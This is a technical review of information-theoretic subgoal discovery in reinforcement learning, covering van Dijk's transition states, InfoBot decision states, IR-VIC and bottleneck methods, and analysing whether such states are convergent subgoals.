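The 2010 paper maps where an agent needs new goal information in a world of six rooms, averaged over runs of up to five steps. In cells where the agent needs a lot of new goal information, it also needs a lot in total, but the reverse is not true. Two of the cells with the highest totals differ only slightly in total, but the agent needs much more new information in the one in front of a doorway. In the other, it mostly needs information it was already using. The largest transitions are at doorways and corners.

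From this result, van Dijk and colleagues propose a general definition of a subgoal. An agent achieves a subgoal when its task changes significantly in kind, meaning that a part of the goal it had not yet used starts to guide its actions. A *transition state* is a state where new goal information is high compared with the surrounding states. They give no numerical threshold for "high", so anyone listing subgoals has to choose one.

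In the thesis, van Dijk maps both new and discarded information in a six-room world. Around the doorways, both are high. He explains this by following an agent from one room to a goal in the next:

1. In the first room, the agent only needs to know that its goal is somewhere else and which doorway leads there.
2. In the doorway, it has finished using that information and can discard it.
3. As it enters the next room, it needs to know where in that room the goal is, so it loads this for the first time.

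New information also peaks at the crossing points between doorways, with no matching peak in discarded information. An agent passing through a room on its way to another already knows that its goal is not behind it. At the crossing point, it also needs to know which of the remaining exits to take. It still relies on what it knew before, because it has to move away from where it came from as well as towards the right exit. Van Dijk therefore distinguishes two kinds of natural subgoal. At a doorway, the agent replaces one piece of goal information with another, while at a crossing point it adds to what it has.

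His explanation of doorways is slightly too simple for his own formula, which counts information as discarded only if the present state and action don't already reveal it. If there are only two rooms and agents start in the first, any agent that steps through the doorway must have a goal in the second. Knowing the agent's past adds nothing, so the discarded information is zero. The same is true at H in the gate example. An agent there no longer needs to know that its goal isn't Z, but being at H already shows this. H's numbers therefore make it a crossing point, even though it lies just behind a gate.

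Information can be discarded at a doorway only if agents arrive there with pasts that reveal different things about their goals. Suppose there are two rows of three rooms, with a doorway between every pair of neighbours. Two agents walk east from the top left room into the top middle room. One started in the top left room and might be on its way to the bottom middle room. The other started in the bottom left room and can't be going there, since it could have gone straight through the doorway between those two rooms. Their pasts therefore reveal different things about their goals, but in the doorway both step east. Information counts as discarded when the agent doesn't need it for its present action, so this difference is discarded even though it will matter again in the next room, where the agents have to choose a direction.

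Another complication is that van Dijk's maps show each cell's contribution to the average, which is the information at that cell multiplied by how often the agent is there. Agents pass through doorways often, so doorways stand out on both maps even if the information per visit is moderate. Visit frequency doesn't as easily explain why crossing points have a peak in new information but not in discarded information, because both maps use the same weights.

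Van Dijk suggests that the large amount of information discarded at doorways might be related to experiments in which people forgot things when they walked through a door. He doesn't test the idea. His agents have no memory that could fail, and the formula measures only how much information they no longer need.

### Sorting goals into rooms

If doorways are where one piece of goal information replaces another, the goals on each side of a doorway should form natural groups. Van Dijk tests this by letting the agent's actions depend on its goal only through a label with a few possible values. He then looks for the assignment of goals to labels that preserves the most information relevant to action. In the six-room world, every goal cell gets a single label, cells with the same label are connected, and the boundaries tend to lie at doorways.

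To choose the number of labels, van Dijk divides the goal information they carry by the maximum they could carry, which is log₂ of the number of labels. In symmetric worlds with 4, 6 and 9 rooms, this ratio is highest when there are as many labels as rooms. In an asymmetric six-room world, it is highest with seven labels, because the large north-east room splits in two.

The exception arises because, when every goal has exactly one label, the information the labels carry is the entropy of the label, which is greatest when all the groups have the same probability. With equally likely goals, the ratio therefore measures only how even the groups are in size. It favours using as many labels as there are rooms when the rooms are about equally large, but it can favour splitting a room that is much larger than the rest. The differences are also small, and van Dijk plots them on a scale from 0.97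 to 1. The positions of the boundaries are better evidence for natural groups than the number of labels.

### Turning transition states into options

Subgoals are useful in reinforcement learning because an agent can learn how to reach a subgoal once and reuse the skill for many tasks. The standard way to represent such a skill is an *option*, from Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999). They give the example of a traveller deciding whether to go to a distant city. She first weighs the whole journey against its expense, and then has to choose at each leg whether to fly or drive and whether to take a taxi. An agent with options can likewise choose between whole courses of action in the same way as it chooses between single steps. An option has three parts:

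- the states in which the agent may start it;
- a policy that the agent follows while it is running;
- the probability, in each state, that it ends there.

Van Dijk and Polani (2011), in *Grounding subgoals in information transitions*, take transition states as the subgoals for a class of tasks, namely all the goals an agent might have in one fixed environment. They use these states to automatically build a hierarchical policy in the form of options. *InfoBot* credits them with first connecting the information that actions carry about goals to the structure of decision-making.

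A common way to turn a subgoal into an option is to end the option at the subgoal and train its policy with an artificial reward for getting there. In the gate example, one such option could take the agent from S to H for any of the eight goals behind the gate. The agent would decide at S whether to use the option, and would load the remaining 3 bits about the goal only when the option ended.

In an example this small, the option replaces a single action. But suppose getting from S to H took five steps, with four actions available at each step and only one of them right. An agent still acting at random would get there without a mistake once in 4⁵ = 1,024 attempts. With the option as a fifth choice at S, it would get there about one time in five. But for an agent with goal Z, the option would be one more wrong choice to rule out.

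Transition states are sensible places for one option to end and another to begin. *Abstract Value Iteration for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a planning method that could use them this way. The method takes a list of subgoal regions as given, and the list should include every subgoal that an optimal policy might need. Each option starts in one region and ends when the agent enters another. Information transitions are one possible source of these regions.

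Calculating new goal information requires a policy for every goal, so the agent must already know how to reach all of them before it can find the transition states. Options built from these states therefore can't help it learn those goals. They could still help with goals that arise later in the same environment, or make a policy easier to store and use.

### Comparison with bottleneck methods

Most methods for finding subgoals look for bottlenecks instead. When van Dijk and colleagues reviewed the field in 2010, they mentioned methods that count visits to states and methods that analyse the graph of transitions between them. McGovern and Barto (2001) look for states that appear regularly on successful runs. Menache and colleagues look for a narrow cut, a small set of transitions whose removal would separate one part of the graph from another. Şimşek and Barto use *betweenness*, which measures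 how many of the shortest paths between pairs of states pass through a given state.

All of these methods tend to find doorways. A doorway is on many successful runs, it is the narrowest link between two rooms, and if it is the only link, every shortest path between them passes through it. The large information transitions are also at doorways, so both approaches find the most obvious subgoals on the standard test case.

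Betweenness and new goal information give different results for corridors. Suppose we add a single corridor cell, C, between S and H in the gate example. The shortest path passes through C for 9 pairs of states (S to H, and S to each of E1 to E8) and through H for 16 pairs (S and C to each of E1 to E8). Betweenness therefore ranks H first and C second, and S scores zero because no path leads into it. New goal information is 3 bits at H, 0.503 bits at S, and zero at C, where the agent has nothing to decide. *InfoBot* describes an extreme case, a layout in which every state is a bottleneck but only the junction is a decision state.

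At crossing points, by contrast, an agent may have to decide even though the space around it is open. A graph cut there would not separate anything, because the agent could walk around the crossing point. Betweenness might pick out some of the same cells, because many shortest paths between rooms cross there. But betweenness gives each state a single score, so it has no equivalent of van Dijk's contrast between new and discarded information, which distinguishes crossing points from doorways.

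The methods also need different things from the agent. One can look for cuts or calculate plain betweenness from a record of which states lead to which, before the agent has learned to reach any particular goal. The result stays the same if some goals become more common. New goal information depends on how probable each goal is. When the probability of Z rises from one ninth to a half, the value at S doubles from 0.503 bits to 1 bit, although the layout is the same. This is an advantage for someone who wants subgoals that suit the agent's actual tasks, but a disadvantage if the distribution of goals is unknown.

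Van Dijk and colleagues argue that their definition is more fundamental than the others because it assumes only that organisms use information sparingly. They say earlier methods rely on a designer's assumptions about what makes a good subgoal. The information measure does find doorways without anyone defining them in advance, but someone still has to choose the goals, their probabilities, the set of actions and the threshold at which a transition counts as large.

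Van Dijk and colleagues also noted that hardly anyone had compared how well the existing methods performed, since most papers showed only that their own method sped up learning on certain tasks. *Optimal Options for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Under Time Constraints* (2020) reports exhaustive searches for the best set of options over a distribution of tasks that, like van Dijk's goals, share the same states, actions and transitions. The best set varied with how much time the agent had to learn, and popular ways of creating options were often sub-optimal in some conditions. Exhaustive search is practical only for small problems, but the result is a reason to doubt that any fixed property of a state, such as betweenness or new goal information, will always identify the subgoals that help an agent learn fastest.

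## Learning agents that find subgoals by limiting goal information

Van Dijk's algorithm keeps a table of action probabilities for every pair of state and goal. This works for a few hundred grid cells, but not for an agent acting in a building it has never seen. Around 2018 and 2019, several groups trained neural networks under the same kind of limit on goal information. Some of them also tested whether the states where a network still used its goal were good places for another agent to explore.

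### Penalising goal information in a network

The most direct descendant of van Dijk and Polani's work is *InfoBot*, by Anirudh Goyal and colleagues. Their network takes a state and a goal as input and gives a probability for each action. They train it to maximise

J = E[r] − β I(A;G|S)

where E[r] is the average reward. A larger β means a heavier penalty on goal information, so it works in the opposite direction to van Dijk's β.

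The penalty is the average gap between the agent's policy for its present goal and its default policy π₀, the average over goals:

I(A;G|S) = E[D(π(·|s,g) ‖ π₀(·|s))]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. Goyal and colleagues call a state a *decision state* if the agent departs from its default policy there despite the penalty. For an optimal agent in the gate example, the gap equals the fall in an observer's uncertainty. At S, this is 0.17 bits for a goal behind the gate and 3.17 bits for Z. At the hub, it is 3 bits.

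Decision states are places with high relevant goal information, and only some of them are transition states in van Dijk's sense. For the woman walking to the station, the square would be as much a decision state as the start.

Calculating π₀ exactly requires a sum over all goals, which may be too many to list, and the agent may not know how likely each one is. Goyal and colleagues get round this in two steps. First, they split the network into an encoder, which turns the state and the goal into a random code M, and a decoder, which chooses an action from the state and M. Information about the goal can reach the action only through the code, so

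I(A;G|S) ≤ I(M;G|S)

and limiting the information in the code also limits the information in the action. Second, they replace the average code over all goals, p(M|s), with a fixed distribution q, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. In any state s,

average over goals of D(p(M|s,g) ‖ q) = I(M;G|S=s) + D(p(M|s) ‖ q)

The last term can't be negative, so the left-hand side is never less than the information in the code. It is also easy to estimate, because each run needs only its own goal. The quantity that the agent learns to maximise is therefore

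E[r − β D(p(M|s,g) ‖ q)]

which is never greater than J.

If the goal doesn't affect the best action, the encoder can produce the distribution q for every goal, and the penalty is zero. If the goal matters, the penalty is at least as large as the amount of goal information the agent uses, and usually larger. The approximation may therefore overstate how much goal information a decision state requires, but it doesn't encourage the network to use goal information in other states.

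The published derivation contains two sign errors. One inequality is reversed, and the formula for the modified reward adds the penalty instead of subtracting it, which would reward the agent for using more goal information. The appendix states the bound correctly.

### Tests in larger and unfamiliar worlds

Most of the experiments in *InfoBot* use MiniGrid, a set of simulated grid worlds. In the MultiRoom tasks, the agent starts at one end of a series of rooms and has to reach a square in the farthest room. It sees only a three-by-three patch of cells and gets no reward until it reaches the square. In the FindObj tasks, it starts in the middle room of nine and has to find an object in one of the outer rooms.

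In the first test, an agent trained with the penalty coped better in larger worlds than an ordinary goal-conditioned agent. After training on two rooms, it solved nearly all mazes of ten small rooms, while the ordinary agent solved fewer than half.

On FindObj, Goyal and colleagues tested agents in two sizes of room, both larger than those they had trained in. The agent with the penalty succeeded 81% and 61% of the time, and the ordinary agent 56% and 36%. An agent with the same encoder and decoder but no penalty succeeded 44% and 24% of the time, so the design of the network doesn't explain the improvement. Goyal and colleagues also trained agents on a 6 by 6 maze in a game with dead ends, then tested them on an 11 by 11 one. The agent with the penalty reached its goal 64% of the time, and the best of the alternatives 47%.

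Goyal and colleagues also observed that the agent with the penalty learned to follow walls in MultiRoom. In FindObj, where it could see a whole room at once, it stayed near the middle of each room and went straight from doorway to doorway. Both habits are useful whatever the goal is.

The second question was whether decision states could guide a new agent. Goyal and colleagues froze the trained encoder, discarded the decoder, and trained a new policy in a different layout with the reward

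r = r_env + (β/√c(s)) D(p(M|s,g) ‖ q)

where r_env is the ordinary reward and c(s) is the number of times the agent has visited the state. The bonus is therefore largest at states where the old network relied on its goal, and it shrinks as the new agent keeps going back. With exact values for the gap, an agent with goal E3 in the gate example would earn a bonus of 0.17β for its first visit to S and 3β for its first visit to the hub. A corridor between them would earn it nothing.

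The encoder was trained in worlds with two rooms. In new worlds with three rooms, agents with the decision-state bonus succeeded 90% of the time. Agents with a visit-count bonus for reaching rarely visited states did slightly better, at 95%, as did agents with a curiosity bonus for reaching states where their predictions were poor. With five rooms, the success rate was 85% with the decision-state bonus, 54% with the curiosity bonus, and 0% with the visit-count bonus. The visit-count bonus is a particularly good comparison because it uses the same formula as the decision-state bonus, with the divergence replaced by 1.

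These results had some weaknesses. For the grid worlds, Goyal and colleagues tried five values of β in each environment and plotted the results that showed the most improvement. They also reported gains on simulated walking robots and Atari games, but these tasks had no explicit goals, so they used as goals the states that the agent itself rated highly.

MultiRoom is also a poor test of whether decision states are convergent subgoals. Its rooms form a series, so the agent must go through every doorway no matter where the goal is in the last room. A bonus for reaching doorways would help even if the agent had nothing to decide at them. The experiments measure how often agents succeed, which doesn't show how many goals require a given state.

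### Goals that the agent invents

An encoder like this needs someone to supply goals during training. *IR-VIC* (Modhe, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2019) replaces those goals with options that the agent invents. At the start of each run, the agent draws a label Ω at random and follows a policy that depends on it. A second network predicts the label from where the agent ends up. The agent gets more reward when the prediction is right, so it learns to make different labels lead reliably to different places. This objective is a form of empowerment. *IR-VIC* adds a penalty on I(Ω;A|S), the information about the label that each action uses. The subgoals are the states where this information stays high despite the penalty.

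They also proved that the two parts of the objective limit each other. The final state depends on the label only through the state and action just before it, and the same argument applies to each earlier step. It follows that

I(Ω;S_f|S₀) ≤ Σ I(Ω;A_t|S_t,S₀)

where S₀ is the first state and S_f the last. If the gate example had nine equally likely labels, one for each end state, both sides would be 3.17 bits. An agent therefore can't make its labels lead to different places without using information about them on the way. When Modhe and colleagues set β to 1, the penalty was so heavy that in some cases the agent learned no options at all.

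The limit would also fail if the agent could work out its label from its past. An agent that has walked north for ten steps could infer that its label is "north" without getting that information through the code. Modhe and colleagues therefore let the encoder use the whole history but gave the part of the network that chooses actions only the present observation.

Modhe and colleagues' most useful result for judging *InfoBot* came from testing it again. Its code was not public, so they wrote their own version. They also trained all the agents for about ten times as many steps. The table shows success rates in new layouts, with standard errors for the second test.

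| Bonus for visiting | 3 small rooms, *InfoBot* | 5 small rooms, *InfoBot* | 5 small rooms, Modhe and colleagues | 6 large rooms, Modhe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely visited states | 95% | 0% | 99.7 ± 0.1% | 86.8 ± 2.2% |
| Decision states, from given goals | 90% | 85% | 79.1 ± 11.6% | 90.9 ± 1.2% |
| Decision states, from invented options | – | – | 99.4 ± 0.2% | 92.9 ± 1.2% |
| States scored by an untrained network | – | – | 98.8 ± 0.7% | 79.5 ± 5.2% |

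The advantage over counting visits disappeared in the environment with five small rooms. Even an untrained network, whose scores are essentially noise, led to nearly perfect success. One explanation is that decision states helped agents learn faster in the original test, and the visit-count agents caught up when they had more time. As Modhe and colleagues point out, the rooms are also so small that every cell is a corner or a doorway. Decision states can therefore hardly be distinguished from other states in this environment.

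Six large rooms make a better test, because an agent can waste a lot of time in the middle of a room. Here the bonus from invented options beat visit counts by about 6 percentage points, and the bonus from given goals beat them by about 4. The second difference is less than twice its standard error, so it could be due to chance. An extra bonus for corners and doorways, which Modhe and colleagues specified by hand, did no better than visit counts (85.9%). This suggests that the learned scores contained more useful information than a list of landmarks. Bad scores can do harm, though, since a bonus from DIAYN, a related method for learning skills without rewards, reduced success to 0.1%.

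The marked states can therefore help an agent in layouts it has never seen, but the benefit was modest in the more demanding comparison. These states are also harder to interpret as convergent subgoals because the agent invents its own goals. A state can score highly because it separates the options the agent happened to learn, which may not resemble the goals anyone would give it.

An agent may not need goals to find doorways. In *Probabilistic World Modeling with Asymmetric Distance Measure*, Song (2024) let an agent wander at random through five small grid worlds and trained a network to estimate how easily the agent could get from one state to another. States that only a few paths lead through stood apart from the rest, and Song treated them as subgoals. The method found doorways but also long passages, where an agent may have nothing to decide. The subgoals depend on where the agent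 is. In Song's example, the entrance to a theme park is a subgoal for someone arriving, who needs a ticket, but not for someone leaving.

### Later work on bottlenecks

Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, uses a similar bottleneck to compress an agent's description of its states and actions rather than its goal information. Goyal and colleagues chose the compression strength, β, by trying several values. Rosas's agent instead starts with a coarse description and refines it once the remaining learning error is about as small as the error caused by the coarseness. On small control tasks, the agent performed almost optimally with substantial compression. Each task had a single reward function, so the results don't test whether decision states are useful.

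*InfoBot*'s way of limiting information can also be a poor choice. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) describes tests on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks with written instructions. Penalising the visual code for departing from a normal distribution, as Goyal and colleagues had done with the goal code, made the robot less successful. Setting a fixed limit on the number of visual tokens, whose content depended partly on the instruction, raised average success from 83.2% to 97.0%, and from 55.8% to 95.8% on the tasks where only the instruction specified the goal. This bottleneck makes the robot's visual input depend more on its goal, unlike the penalty on I(A;G|S), which weakens the goal's influence on its actions.

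### Hiding a goal by using a shared key

Goyal and colleagues used the penalty to help agents generalise, but the same objective also trains an agent to conceal its goal. Strouse and colleagues used it to train their agent Alice when Bob was a rival. They noticed that an earlier method for sharing knowledge between tasks used a similar penalty, and suggested that transfer and competition might be linked, but didn't explore this.

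In the first game, Alice moves on a grid of 5 by 5 cells, and her goal is either the top left or the top right corner. When she learned to share her goal, she revealed it with her first move, but when she learned to hide it, she went up as far as she could before turning. Bob took about 30% longer to reach the goal when Alice hid it than when she shared it. This comparison used five Alices of each kind, each paired with the best of ten Bobs.

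Neither strategy makes Alice's path longer, but hiding her goal in the second game does. Alice has to fetch a key before she can open the right one of two doors. Each door has its own key, and a master key opens both but is farther out of her way. She can carry only one key. When she had no reason to hide her goal, she never took the master key. In about half of the training runs with the penalty on goal information, she learned to take it. Bob, who starts closer to the doors, beat or tied with the other Alices almost every time, but he beat or tied with the Alices trained to hide their goal much less than half the time.

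The master key is a convergent subgoal because it helps with both of Alice's goals. *Hierarchical reinforcement learning*, the study of agents that divide tasks into subtasks, often treats keys as subgoals. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of the field, gives a key and a doorway as examples of bottlenecks because each opens up a new region.

The master key also resembles the depot from the variant of the gate example, which is well placed for every goal but off the direct routes. An optimal agent that maximizes only reward has no reason to go to either. A penalty on goal information can make the detour worthwhile, so the agent may pursue something useful for many goals that it would otherwise have ignored.

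Alice reveals one bit about her goal by the time she opens the right door, whichever key she takes. The penalty can still be lower for the master key because it counts the same bit again on every step where her move depends on it, and gives less weight to later steps. If it counted only new goal information and weighted all steps equally, it would be the same for both routes.

An observer can use the same differences between policies to decide when to watch. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) defines *critical decision points* as states where a person's likely actions differ between goals by more than a chosen threshold. A difference between two policies for the same goal counts only if it helps to distinguish that goal from others. In the version of the gate example with two identical gates, a preference for one gate would count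 only if it depended on the goal.

### When limited capacity makes behaviour alike

An agent that can't store separate behaviour for each goal has to reuse some behaviour across goals. In *Trade-Offs Between Tasks Induced by Capacity Constraints Bound the Scope of Intelligence*, Turner, Arumugam and colleagues studied when this reuse helps performance and when it harms it. (Cameron Turner, the first author, is not the Turner who defined POWER.) Their agent starts in the centre of a 3-by-3 grid, and its goal is in one of two other cells. They limited how many bits the agent's internal description could carry about its state, which includes its location and its goal. They then calculated which description within this limit let the agent imitate the optimal policy most closely.

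With goals at opposite edges, such as the top and bottom, one bit of capacity is nearly enough for perfect behaviour. With less capacity and equally likely goals, the agent moved towards each edge half the time, regardless of its goal. Cameron Turner and colleagues call this a "coverall" strategy. When one goal was closer, the agent specialised in it, especially if it was also more common. With goals at opposite corners, an agent with very little capacity moved almost at random.

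The coverall strategy depends partly on whether the agent is trying to earn reward or to imitate an agent that does, because this affects how far a limit on information pushes it towards the most common choice. The best single imitation of two different policies is their average. If an imitating agent couldn't distinguish its goals at S in the gate example, it would take the gate eight times out of nine and be right 80% of the time. An agent that minimises van Dijk's Λ would always take the gate and be right 89% of the time.

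Goals at adjacent corners require more information for perfect behaviour than goals at opposite edges, because the agent has to change direction on the way. But at low capacity, the agent did better with adjacent corners. If the goals are the two top corners, the agent can start towards either one by moving up, so the cell above the centre can be a subgoal for both. With opposite edges, no first move helps with both goals, so a limited agent has no shared subgoal to pursue, though it may still behave the same way for both.

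## Whether these states are subgoals that most goals share

In the gate example, most goals share the hub, and the hub is also where an agent needs the most new information about its goal. To show that transition states are convergent subgoals in general, we would need an argument with four premises:

1. An agent can have many different goals in the same environment.
2. Using information about its goal costs the agent something.
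3. The optimal paths for most of these goals pass through the transition states.
4. The agent aims at these states and doesn't merely pass through them.

### Who asserts each premise

The models in both literatures assume that one environment can serve many goals. Van Dijk and colleagues also claim that using information about a goal takes resources, which they call the information parsimony hypothesis. Turner and colleagues don't need this claim, because their optimal agents can use any amount of information about their goals without any penalty.

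Nobody seems to have made the claim about shared paths in this form. Van Dijk and Polani call transition states subgoals for a class of tasks, which could mean that each state helps with most tasks in the class, or only that the states are good places to divide up behaviour across the class. Turner and colleagues call an action "convergently instrumental" if it helps with a range of objectives. They use the same phrase for the bottleneck states that Menache and colleagues find by cutting a graph, without measuring goal information. Doorways are usually both bottlenecks and transition states, so one could try to connect the two claims through them, but no published work seems to do so.

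The essay *Ultimate ends may be easily hidable behind convergent* comes closest to addressing this question. If we watch a farmer turn the earth, sow and weed, we become more confident that he is growing crops, but we don't learn whether he means to eat or sell them. In general, an agent pursuing a convergent subgoal reveals little about its final goal, because agents with many other goals would do the same. In van Dijk's terms, the farmer's actions carry little goal information.

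This makes it harder to treat convergent subgoals and transition states as the same thing. An agent's actions should reveal little about its goal on the way to a convergent subgoal, but they reveal a lot at a transition state. A state can still be both if the agent's actions start to reveal its goal just as it arrives, as they do at the hub.

### Four test cases

The *visit share* of a state is the probability, over the goal distribution, that an optimal agent passes through it. For the hub it is 8/9, or 89%. If a goal has several equally good routes, the visit share depends on which one the agent takes. The start always has a visit share of 100%, but it doesn't count as a subgoal because the agent is already there.

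The hub lies just inside a gate, so it can stand for a simple doorway. It has 3 bits of new goal information and most goals share it, as the argument requires. This is less clear in a larger building, such as one with two rows of three equal rooms and a doorway between every pair of neighbours. If the starting room and the goal's room are chosen at random, the agent goes through 1.39 of the seven doorways on average, so the average doorway is on the route for only 20% of journeys. No doorway's share could exceed 39%, even if every tie between routes went in its favour. The share can be higher from a fixed starting point. For example, an agent that starts in the top left room could use the doorway to the top middle room for goals in four of the six rooms. Doorways can therefore stand out on a map of new goal information even if no single doorway is on the way to most goals.

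Suppose there are eight equally likely goals, and the start has two branches, each leading to a hub with four of the goals behind it. The agent needs 1 bit of goal information at the start, the most that a choice between two actions can require. But the agent is already at the start, so reaching it is not a subgoal, and no later state is on the way to more than half of the goals. The hubs are also transition states, with 2 bits each, and each has a visit share of 50%. With four branches and two goals behind each hub, the hubs would still have 1 bit each, but their visit shares would fall to 25%. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) cites an argument that agents with different goals may just as naturally pursue different intermediate strategies. In this layout, agents whose goals are on different branches do so from the first step.

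Suppose an agent starts in the south-west corner of an open room of three by three cells, with exits in the middle of the north and east walls. It is equally likely to want either exit. If it uses as little goal information as possible in every cell, it goes to the centre first, whichever exit it wants, and then needs 1 bit to choose between north and east. The centre is therefore a transition state with a visit share of 100%.

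But agents can avoid the centre without walking any farther. An agent that wants the north exit can walk up the west wall and then turn east, and one that wants the east exit can walk along the south wall and then turn north. If agents do this, the visit share of the centre is zero. If they toss a coin whenever two moves are equally good, it is 75%, and the centre still has 0.918 bits of new goal information.

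Suppose that the path from S towards the hub first reaches K, where there is a key. The agent can take the key and go through the gate to H, or leave the key and end up in L, a yard with no way out. No agent has L as a goal.

All eight goals behind the gate require the key, so every agent that reaches K takes it. Taking it reveals nothing about which of the eight goals the agent has, so the new goal information at K is zero. It is still 0.503 bits at S and 3 bits at H. The key is therefore a convergent subgoal but not a transition state. It also has high POWER, because it keeps eight end states within reach.

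Suppose L is added as a tenth goal and all ten are equally likely. Agents with nine of the goals reach K, where eight take the key and the one with goal L leaves it. The share of goals that require the key falls from 89% to 80%, yet the key looks more like a transition state because the new goal information at K rises from zero to 0.503 bits.

Being a transition state is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a state to be shared by most goals. Most goals share the key state, though it isn't a transition state, and the small hubs behind the fork are transition states that most goals don't share.

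### What goal information tracks

The key case suggests that the measure is better interpreted as how much goals disagree about which action to take in a state. Suppose there are two possible actions and each goal has one best action. If every goal that brings an agent to this state requires the same action, the new goal information is zero. It is 0.503 bits if eight in nine of these goals require that action, 0.811 bits if three in four do, and 1 bit if half do.

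A peak after a stretch of low values marks where the paths to different goals diverge. In the variant with a corridor before the hub, the corridor and the hub have the same visit share, but only the hub has a peak. This is useful for building an option, because the hub is the last state on the shared stretch that the agent can head for without knowing which of the eight goals it has.

The stretch before the peak is more useful for predicting an agent's behaviour. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* describes convergence in terms of prediction. We may be able to predict some of the states an agent will pass through even if we know neither its exact actions nor its final goal. In the gate example, an observer can be 89% confident that the agent will go to H, but can only guess which exit it will take from there.

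But zero goal information doesn't always mean that the goals have something important in common. Suppose the path to the hub has a junction, P, with two identical passages that both lead to H. No agent needs to know its goal to choose between them, so the new goal information at P is zero, as it is at K. The predictability of the choice doesn't distinguish P from K either. An agent might toss a coin at P, but it might also go left every time, which is as predictable as taking the key.

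K and P differ in the values of their actions. With a discount factor of 0.9, taking the key is worth 9 for all eight goals, and leaving it is worth 0. At P, both passages are worth 8.1. An information measure computed only from the actions agents take can't detect this difference, because the difference depends on what would have happened if they had acted otherwise.

### A repaired criterion

We can therefore try to combine visit share and goal information with a measure of lost value. For a state x and a goal g, let

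loss(x,g) = V(S,g) − V(S,g, avoiding x)

where V(S,g) is the best value the agent can attain from the start, and the last term is the best value it can attain if it never enters x. If the loss is positive and actions have certain outcomes, every optimal agent with goal g passes through x, because any route around x would be worse. The share of goals with a positive loss is therefore never greater than the visit share, however the agent breaks ties.

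The criterion has three parts:

- More than half of the goal distribution must have a positive loss if the agent avoids the state.
- For most of the goals that bring an agent there, at least one available action must be worse than the best one.
- Goal information then sorts the states that remain. A low value indicates a preparation that the goals have in common, and a high value indicates the end of a shared route.

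| State | Visit share | Goals that lose value if the agent avoids it | New goal information | Loss from a wrong action there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub H | 89% | 89% | 3 bits | Whole reward |
| K, where the key lies | 89% | 89% | 0 | Whole reward |
| P, with two identical passages | 89% | 89% | 0 | None |
| Each small hub after the even fork | 50% | 50% | 2 bits | Whole reward |
| Centre of the open room | 0–100% | 0% | Up to 1 bit | Two extra steps |

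Visit share alone would count the centre of the open room as a subgoal whenever agents happened to pass through it. The lost-value condition rules this out. H, K and P all meet the visit-share condition, but P fails the lost-value condition because no action there is a mistake. Corridor cells fail it for the same reason. H and K are therefore subgoals that most goals share, although their goal information shows that they are different kinds.

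The criterion excludes both hubs in the variant with two identical gates, because an agent can avoid either one without losing anything by going to the other. Yet every agent with one of the eight goals has to go to one of them. We could treat the two hubs as a single set and ask what the agent loses by avoiding both. But the set of all states other than the start would pass that test in almost any environment, so we would need some other reason to group particular states.

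*Ultimate ends may be easily hidable behind convergent* discusses this kind of interchangeability at length. Two pieces of gold can do the same jobs, so a plan that depends on having gold doesn't depend on which piece. Money and energy are interchangeable in a different way, because one form is fairly easy to convert into another. A criterion that considers states one at a time will miss subgoals like these.

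The size of the loss matters too. If the second hub were one step farther away than the first, an agent that avoided the first would get 8.1 instead of 9. The first hub would then satisfy the criterion for eight of the nine goals, even though avoiding it would reduce the reward by only 10%. We could require a larger loss, but the threshold would be as arbitrary as the one for a "high" information transition.

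Finally, the criterion takes a lot of computation to check. In van Dijk's grid of about 675 cells, testing every cell against every goal would require solving roughly 456,000 planning problems. Visit share is much easier to estimate from sampled runs and could be used first to rule out states, since a state with a visit share below one half can't satisfy the criterion.

### Is goal information costly?

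The hub's visit share and the 3 bits needed there would be the same without a penalty on using goal information. The penalty increases convergence by making agents ignore unusual goals or take the same route when several are equally good. In the open room, for example, it raises the centre's visit share from 75%, for an agent that breaks ties at random, to 100%.

The biological argument that organisms economise on information rests mainly on the energy needed to process it. Besides the figure for the human brain, van Dijk and colleagues cite an estimate that a resting blowfly's retina accounts for 10% of its energy use. In his thesis, van Dijk also considers two objections to the idea that organisms economise in this way.

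The neuroscientist Horace Barlow was an early proponent of the theory that brains remove redundancy from what they sense, but he later pointed out that there are many more neurons at higher levels of the brain, which suggests that redundancy increases there. Van Dijk replies that his hypothesis is about discarding unimportant information, not compressing what is important. If the brain represents every piece of information with a lot of redundancy, an organism saves even more by ignoring what it doesn't need.

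The other objection is that some senses work close to the limits of physics. Cells in a toad's retina can respond to a single photon, and a viper's heat sensor can detect a difference of 0.003 degrees. If evolution always pushes towards more acute senses, there may be no trade-off. Van Dijk answers by pointing to animals that have lost senses they no longer needed, such as blind cavefish and moths that can't hear.

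These replies make it plausible that sensing takes considerable energy, but they are weaker evidence that keeping a goal in mind does. The energy figures are for whole organs, so they don't show how much more energy a person uses to remember that she wants tea rather than a sandwich. Van Dijk and colleagues cite research that assigns maintaining goals to the prefrontal cortex. They reasonably infer, but do not measure, that this takes effort, as any information processing does.

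Research on how subgoals make problems easier to solve provides a second line of evidence. In *Divide et impera*, Maisto, Donnarumma and Pezzulo (2015) tested this in a standard four-room environment, using a planner that chose subgoals based on how complex the resulting smaller problems would be to describe. It took fewer inference steps than an equivalent planner without subgoals and found more compact programs for controlling the agent. They also argue that their model explains activity in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys solving planning problems, and that subgoals reduce the load on working memory.

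*Problem Solving as Probabilistic Inference with Subgoaling* (Donnarumma, Maisto and Pezzulo, 2016) applies a similar approach to the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves three discs of different sizes between three rods, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. There are 27 possible positions. Each position's score is the sum of the weights of all the programs that lead to it from any starting position, and each extra bit in a program's length halves its weight. A position therefore scores highly if many short programs lead to it. Donnarumma and colleagues describe this score as related to an earlier method that measures how much information an agent must maintain about its goal in each state.

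However, a position can be easy to reach from many places without being one that many solutions require. The largest disc can move from only six positions, so any solution that moves it has to pass through one of them. These bottlenecks score 0.0355 each, less than every other position except the three with all the discs on one rod. The six positions one move away from those three have the highest score, 0.0465.

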